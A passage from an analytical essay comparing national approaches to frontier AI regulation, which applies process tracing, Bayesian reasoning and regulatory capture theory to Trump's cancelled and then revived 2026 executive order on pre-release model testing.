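| Australia | A 2024 proposal for ten mandatory guardrails | Economists' advice and hopes of investment; later, public worry and the Medicare breach | Dropped the guardrails in December 2025; announced a regulator in November 2026 | No law specific to frontier AI. The government plans AI laws from 2027 |

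The comparison suggests that strong evidence of danger is not enough to produce a binding law. In Britain, Burnham's business secretary ruled out a law despite a written warning from Burnham's own experts, a wave of AI-assisted attacks and a suspected AI-enabled attack on a government department. Australia announced a regulator after a breach that its prime minister called unacceptable, though he considered its direct effects minor.

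Dependence on investment is also a weak general explanation. Economists expect Australia's data-centre boom to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had large projects there awaiting approval when the government toughened its plans. Those projects may even have given the government leverage, because a company waiting for a permit has good reason to avoid antagonising it. However, parliament has not yet passed the law, which makes the Australian case much weaker evidence.

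American pressure explains Britain's behaviour better than Australia's or the EU's. Australia had already angered Washington by banning under-16s from social media, and it went ahead with its AI plans anyway. The EU kept its rules on general-purpose models. The amount of lobbying is also a poor predictor of policy, since it grew in both Britain and the EU but only the EU ended up with binding rules.

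Changes of leader explain less of the shift in policy than one might expect. Australia changed direction twice under one prime minister, Albanese, while Britain replaced its prime minister and still has no frontier AI bill. Husic's departure may have affected Australian policy in 2025, but ministers revived the idea of binding rules without bringing him back.

An institutional explanation fits these cases better. British and Australian ministers could abandon their plans by doing nothing, because neither government had turned them into law. The EU already had a law, so even a delay needed the agreement of Parliament and the member governments, and took more than six months. The same reasoning applies to the United States, where Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature. But the EU is also a very large market with few frontier AI firms, which could explain its firmness equally well.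 Australia may help to show which explanation is right. If it passes a binding law in 2027 and American companies keep supplying it with their best models, then a country doesn't need a market as big as Europe's to regulate them, and Reynolds's position will be harder to defend.

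## Deciding what caused a shift

Comparing countries can rule out general claims, but explaining a single decision takes evidence about the days around it. Trump's order on advanced AI is a good example because he called off the signing on 21 May 2026 and signed it twelve days later, and both versions of the text are public.

### What happened, and who vouches for it

Most articles about the cancellation repeat a handful of original reports. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gave a detailed account in Politico that same evening. The Washington Post, Axios and Semafor had their own sources, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* covers the order's return. Nearly all the sources are unnamed.

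The reports agree that David Sacks, the former AI czar, took his objections directly to Trump. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning without telling anyone. The call surprised officials, who had briefed Sacks that week and thought he supported the order. Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* quotes the Post's account, in which Sacks said he could accept the order but pushed for a shorter review.

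The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is much less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) cites the Post as saying that their calls helped persuade him. Musk publicly replied that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. These denials are consistent with Axios' report if Trump decided early on Thursday and spoke to both men later that morning, but they contradict the Post's account.

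A named denial doesn't automatically outweigh an anonymous claim. Musk and Meta had reason to avoid blame for stopping a popular measure, and the officials who blamed Sacks had just lost an argument to him. White House phone records would settle the order of the calls. Until somebody releases them, a careful timeline lists Sacks as a contact before the decision and marks the contacts with Musk and Meta as disputed.

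Scheduling is another possible explanation. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly due to chief executives who couldn't come at short notice, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were going to send more junior people. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the White House invited the companies only the day before. The text had taken much longer to prepare, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays a later Politico report.

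| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From late April | The National Cyber Director's office discusses the text with firms including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which set out their red lines | Unnamed source, relayed by TechCentral.ie |
| Week of 18 May | Officials brief Sacks, who asks for a shorter review | Unnamed source, relayed by Raw Story |
| 20 May | The White House invites company leaders. That night Sacks raises concerns | Sacks's concerns rest on an unnamed official quoted by Cai and colleagues |
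| 21 May, morning | Sacks calls Trump | The same unnamed official |
| 21 May | Trump cancels about three hours before the ceremony and says he disliked parts of the text | Trump's own words; the three hours come from Frazier and Rozenshtein |
| 1 June | Senior officials meet, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approves a 30-day version that night | Unnamed sources in WIRED |
| 2 June | Trump signs | Official text |

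### Comparing the draft with the order

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked May draft in full. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but the draft is very unlikely to be a forgery because the order Trump later signed matches it almost word for word. Trump may still have had a slightly different version on his desk on 21 May.

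The draft offered the government access to the most capable models for "up to 90 days" before firms released them to other trusted partners. The White House text shortened this to 30 days. Apart from the new route for technical advice through the Commerce Secretary, the other edits are minor, such as replacing "U.S. Government" with "Federal Government". LaCasse, a writer for the privacy association IAPP, likewise found that the order "virtually mirrors" the draft apart from the length of the access period.

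This comparison corrects several news reports. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the testing in the May draft as mandatory, though the draft says it is voluntary. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* mentions the clause against mandatory licensing alongside the shorter window, as if both were concessions to industry, but the clause was already in the draft in the same words. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, with pushing for that language. They may well have secured it, but it must have been before 21 May.

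Sacks wrote on X that people in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version. This possible concession isn't in either text, and outsiders can't check whether it holds, because that depends on the National Security Agency's classified threshold.

### Hoops and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out the standard tests of process tracing in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997).

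A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If a detective suspects a man of a murder in Boston, the man must have been in Boston that day to be guilty. An alibi clears him, but being in Boston proves very little, since many other people were there too.

In a smoking-gun test, a researcher looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false. Finding a suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun is strong evidence against him, but not finding him that way doesn't clear him, because most murderers leave before anyone arrives.

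Most evidence is weaker than either, and Van Evera called it a "straw in the wind". Occasionally a single piece of evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, as bank camera footage of the robbers' faces might. An email from Trump to his staff on the morning of 21 May, saying that he would have signed if Sacks had not called, would come close to doing this.

Before running the tests, it helps to split the event into three decisions, because what caused one may not have caused the others. Trump cancelled the signing, later agreed to bring the order back, and accepted a shorter window.

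If lobbying caused the cancellation, someone must have put the industry's case to Trump before he made up his mind. Sacks's call meets that condition if Politico's sources are right about its timing. It is harder to show that Trump would have signed without the call. He seemed ready to, since he had let his staff invite the executives. But a source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and if he gave up the plan after a phone call, he probably wasn't very attached to it.

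The evidence is stronger for the shorter window. Three of Politico's sources said that industry officials had asked the White House to cut it from 90 days to 14. A 14-day window in the order would have been almost conclusive evidence of industry influence, since officials would be unlikely to choose that number on their own. They could have chosen 30, a rounder number, without industry pressure, though it could also be a compromise. Still, the window the firms had asked to shorten was almost the only thing that changed in an order of under 1,200 words. WIRED also reports that Trump approved 30 days because he felt that enough of the industry accepted it.

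Officials could also have shortened the review for their own reasons. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt whether the government's testing centre has enough staff to handle all the models that might queue up in 90 days, and cite a three-month period in which companies released six models. That would have been a sensible argument for a 30-day review, but no official makes it in any of the main accounts.

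Firms also lobbied for the order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. After the cancellation, executives at several of the largest firms told officials that their models were only getting more powerful and that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. The common explanation that "the industry" killed the order therefore leaves out the companies that helped revive it.

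**Security concern** easily passes the hoop test as an explanation of why there was an order at all, because officials were worried about Mythos well before May. It also explains why Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent went back to Trump so soon after he had turned them down. But it fails the test for the cancellation and the shorter window. Nothing happened between 21 May and 2 June to make the models less dangerous, and anyone thinking only about security would have kept the 90 days.

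White House officials had been arguing for weeks. On 13 May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that their disagreements, along with preparations for Trump's summit in China, were holding up a response to Mythos. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. When Kevin Hassett compared the plan to drug approval, Wiles rebuked him on social media. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* cites a Politico report of three camps, in which Sacks wanted fewer rules, Pete Hegseth wanted tighter ones, and Wiles and Bessent were in between.

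These quarrels explain the slow drafting better than they explain the cancellation. By 20 May the White House had sent the invitations, and officials thought Sacks had agreed. But the draft order had apparently skipped the usual round of agency comments, so people had less chance to put a late objection in writing.

Whether the shift is attributed to lobbying or infighting depends largely on how a researcher classifies Sacks. The call looks like lobbying because he no longer held his old post and was passing on companies' complaints, but it also looks like infighting because he attended official briefings and Axios still called him an adviser. The facts are the same under either label, so recording what he did is safer than arguing over which label fits. Semafor reports that Musk and others found support among officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office.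 If so, lobbying and infighting were steps in the same process, and it is a mistake to ask which was the real cause.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives a way to say how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if lobbying was decisive on 21 May, divided by the chance of seeing it if lobbying was not decisive. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, or a 50% chance, that lobbying was decisive.

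Sacks reportedly told Trump that the review would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. Within hours, Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. One reader thinks there was a 60% chance of Trump giving that reason if lobbying was decisive, and a 15% chance if it wasn't. Because the reason is four times as likely if lobbying was decisive, the reader's probability that it was decisive rises from 50% to 80%.

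Another reader points out that Trump talks about beating China all the time. She agrees with the 60% but puts the other figure at 40%. That makes her ratio 1.5, which raises the probability only to 60%.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table adds three variations.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
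| 50% | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 20% | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 4, counted twice by mistake | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 50% | 4, then 0.5 for contrary evidence | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A reader who counts Politico's story and an article relaying it as separate evidence gets 94%. That error distorts the probability more than any reasonable disagreement about the ratio. The last row allows for the missing chief executives. A reader who thinks four people were half as likely to mention them if lobbying was decisive would lower the probability from 80% to 67%.

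The arithmetic is too crude to settle anything, but it shows where two readers disagree. They need to count how often Trump mentioned China when he explained other AI decisions, rather than argue about lobbying in general. An estimate of 60% to 80% seems reasonable for the cancellation. It should be higher for the shorter window, because the text moved towards what the firms had asked for.

### Did lobbying change the terms or the direction?

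Lobbying can change a policy's details without changing its direction. The Commerce Department's testing centre already had early access to some new models through a voluntary programme. As Frazier and Rozenshtein point out, the May draft would have extended that arrangement. The signed order did extend it, though on easier terms, so both texts moved towards a larger role for the government in testing. Lobbying would have changed the direction if the order had never returned, or had come back without its section on testing.

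The reversal looked very different at the time. On 24 May Pigman wrote that the administration had no formal plan for the most powerful AI systems and no timeline for producing one. Both statements were fair but out of date nine days later. An official had told Politico that the order was "postponed", which sounded like spin but turned out to be accurate. A researcher who has to judge a reversal within a week should at least say which later events would change the verdict.

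The easier terms helped the firms. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days. With a 90-day review, its next model is ready a month before officials have finished with the current one. A 30-day review is over well before then. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. But the window was a maximum in both versions and taking part was voluntary, so on paper a firm could have offered the government ten days under the May draft too. The cut mostly changed how much time officials could expect without seeming unreasonable.

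Lobbying might have had a larger effect before the May draft. The source who spoke to Axios in June said that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. The May draft was already voluntary, so any dispute over this came earlier. If a draft from late April or early May required testing, and the requirement was removed after firms objected, then lobbying would have decided whether the United States had compulsory testing at all, which matters much more than 60 days. None of the public drafts goes back that far.

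### What it takes to prove capture

Showing that lobbying influenced an order is easier than showing regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many people had assumed that its purpose was to protect the public. An industry wants things only a government can provide, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors and control over prices, and it can offer politicians votes and money in return. Consumers lose, but each loses so little that few bother to organise.

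Stigler described firms that want regulation, but most of the firms that complained in May wanted less of it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this kind of influence corrosive capture, because the industry weakens a rule instead of using it against rivals. The order's list of trusted partners is closer to what Stigler described. Companies on the list can use a new model to prepare their defences before anyone else sees it, and firms already close to officials have the best chance of being included.

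Stigler's theory also makes capture too easy to find, since almost any policy benefits somebody in the industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard. Anyone alleging capture has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence and argument could overturn.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
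3. Show that the industry intended the move, and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

The definition also requires the industry to steer policy this way consistently or repeatedly, so a single order can only be part of the evidence.

The evidence on intent and action is fairly good here. Firms asked for a shorter window, according to three people, and Sacks took their concerns to the president. The two texts also show that policy moved towards what the firms wanted. It is harder to show that it moved away from the public interest.

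If the public interest is to limit the damage from AI-assisted hacking at a reasonable cost, the lost 60 days matter only if officials would have used them to find and fix flaws that they miss in 30. We could tell from records of how long the tests and repairs take, but the tests are classified. A long review might even have made the public less safe, because the scheme is voluntary and can't find flaws in the models of firms that decline to join. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that several executives said their companies might not be ready to hand over models 90 days ahead.

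By this standard, the shorter window is a good example of influence, but it hasn't been shown to be capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule still helps but less than it should. Even someone who is sure that 30 days is too short should probably call this weak capture, because a month's access is better than none.

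The same questions apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. They supported a review that would require more effort from a company with fewer staff, and a place among the trusted partners could be valuable to their customers. If the framework turns out to favour them, their support for it counts as intent and action as much as Sacks's phone call does.

### Who decides what the public interest is?

One objection is that people disagree about what the public interest is, so a researcher can find or dismiss capture by choosing a definition. Sacks could say that the public needs America to stay ahead of China, and that a shorter review serves that need better. He argued that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already holding back their most dangerous models. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but acknowledge that a 90-day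 wait has a real downside, and that reasonable people can disagree about whether to accept it.

Opinion polls don't resolve this. Kahn cites one in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests of AI models before release. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, ran the poll, and support for tests doesn't establish how long they should last. The order's stated aims don't resolve it either, because they include both innovation and security without ranking them.

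Carpenter and Moss accept that any definition of the public interest can be challenged, so they ask researchers to state theirs openly. Researchers can write down two definitions before looking at the evidence, then apply both. Under a definition that puts security first, the cut moved policy away from the public interest if the extra time would have turned up more flaws. Under one that puts speed first, the cut moved policy towards the public interest, so there was no capture even though the firms got much of what they wanted. When the conclusion depends on the definition, the remaining disagreement is about values, and more phone records won't resolve it.

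### Where these judgements go wrong

A common mistake is to study only dramatic reversals. Reporters wrote a great deal about the cancelled ceremony, but far fewer people noticed that the Commerce Department had signed agreements earlier in the year to test frontier models before release, and that no phone call had stopped them. Studying only cancelled signings will always make lobbying look powerful, because it leaves out the cases where lobbying failed. A better method is to list every AI measure the White House planned over a period, including those that went ahead on schedule, and choose cases from that list.

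People also infer causes from timing alone. Timing can rule out a call that came too late, as Musk's may have. But Sacks's call and the news that several chief executives weren't coming both came shortly before the cancellation, so timing can't show which of them caused it.

Ignoring pressure that didn't work distorts the picture more than any other mistake. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters wrote to the president asking him to test and approve powerful models before release, but he made neither testing nor approval compulsory. OpenAI's support did not keep the May signing on schedule. The firms that wanted a 14-day window didn't get it. Sacks, who "hated" the order according to an Axios source, delayed it by twelve days, then listened by phone to the meeting that revived it.
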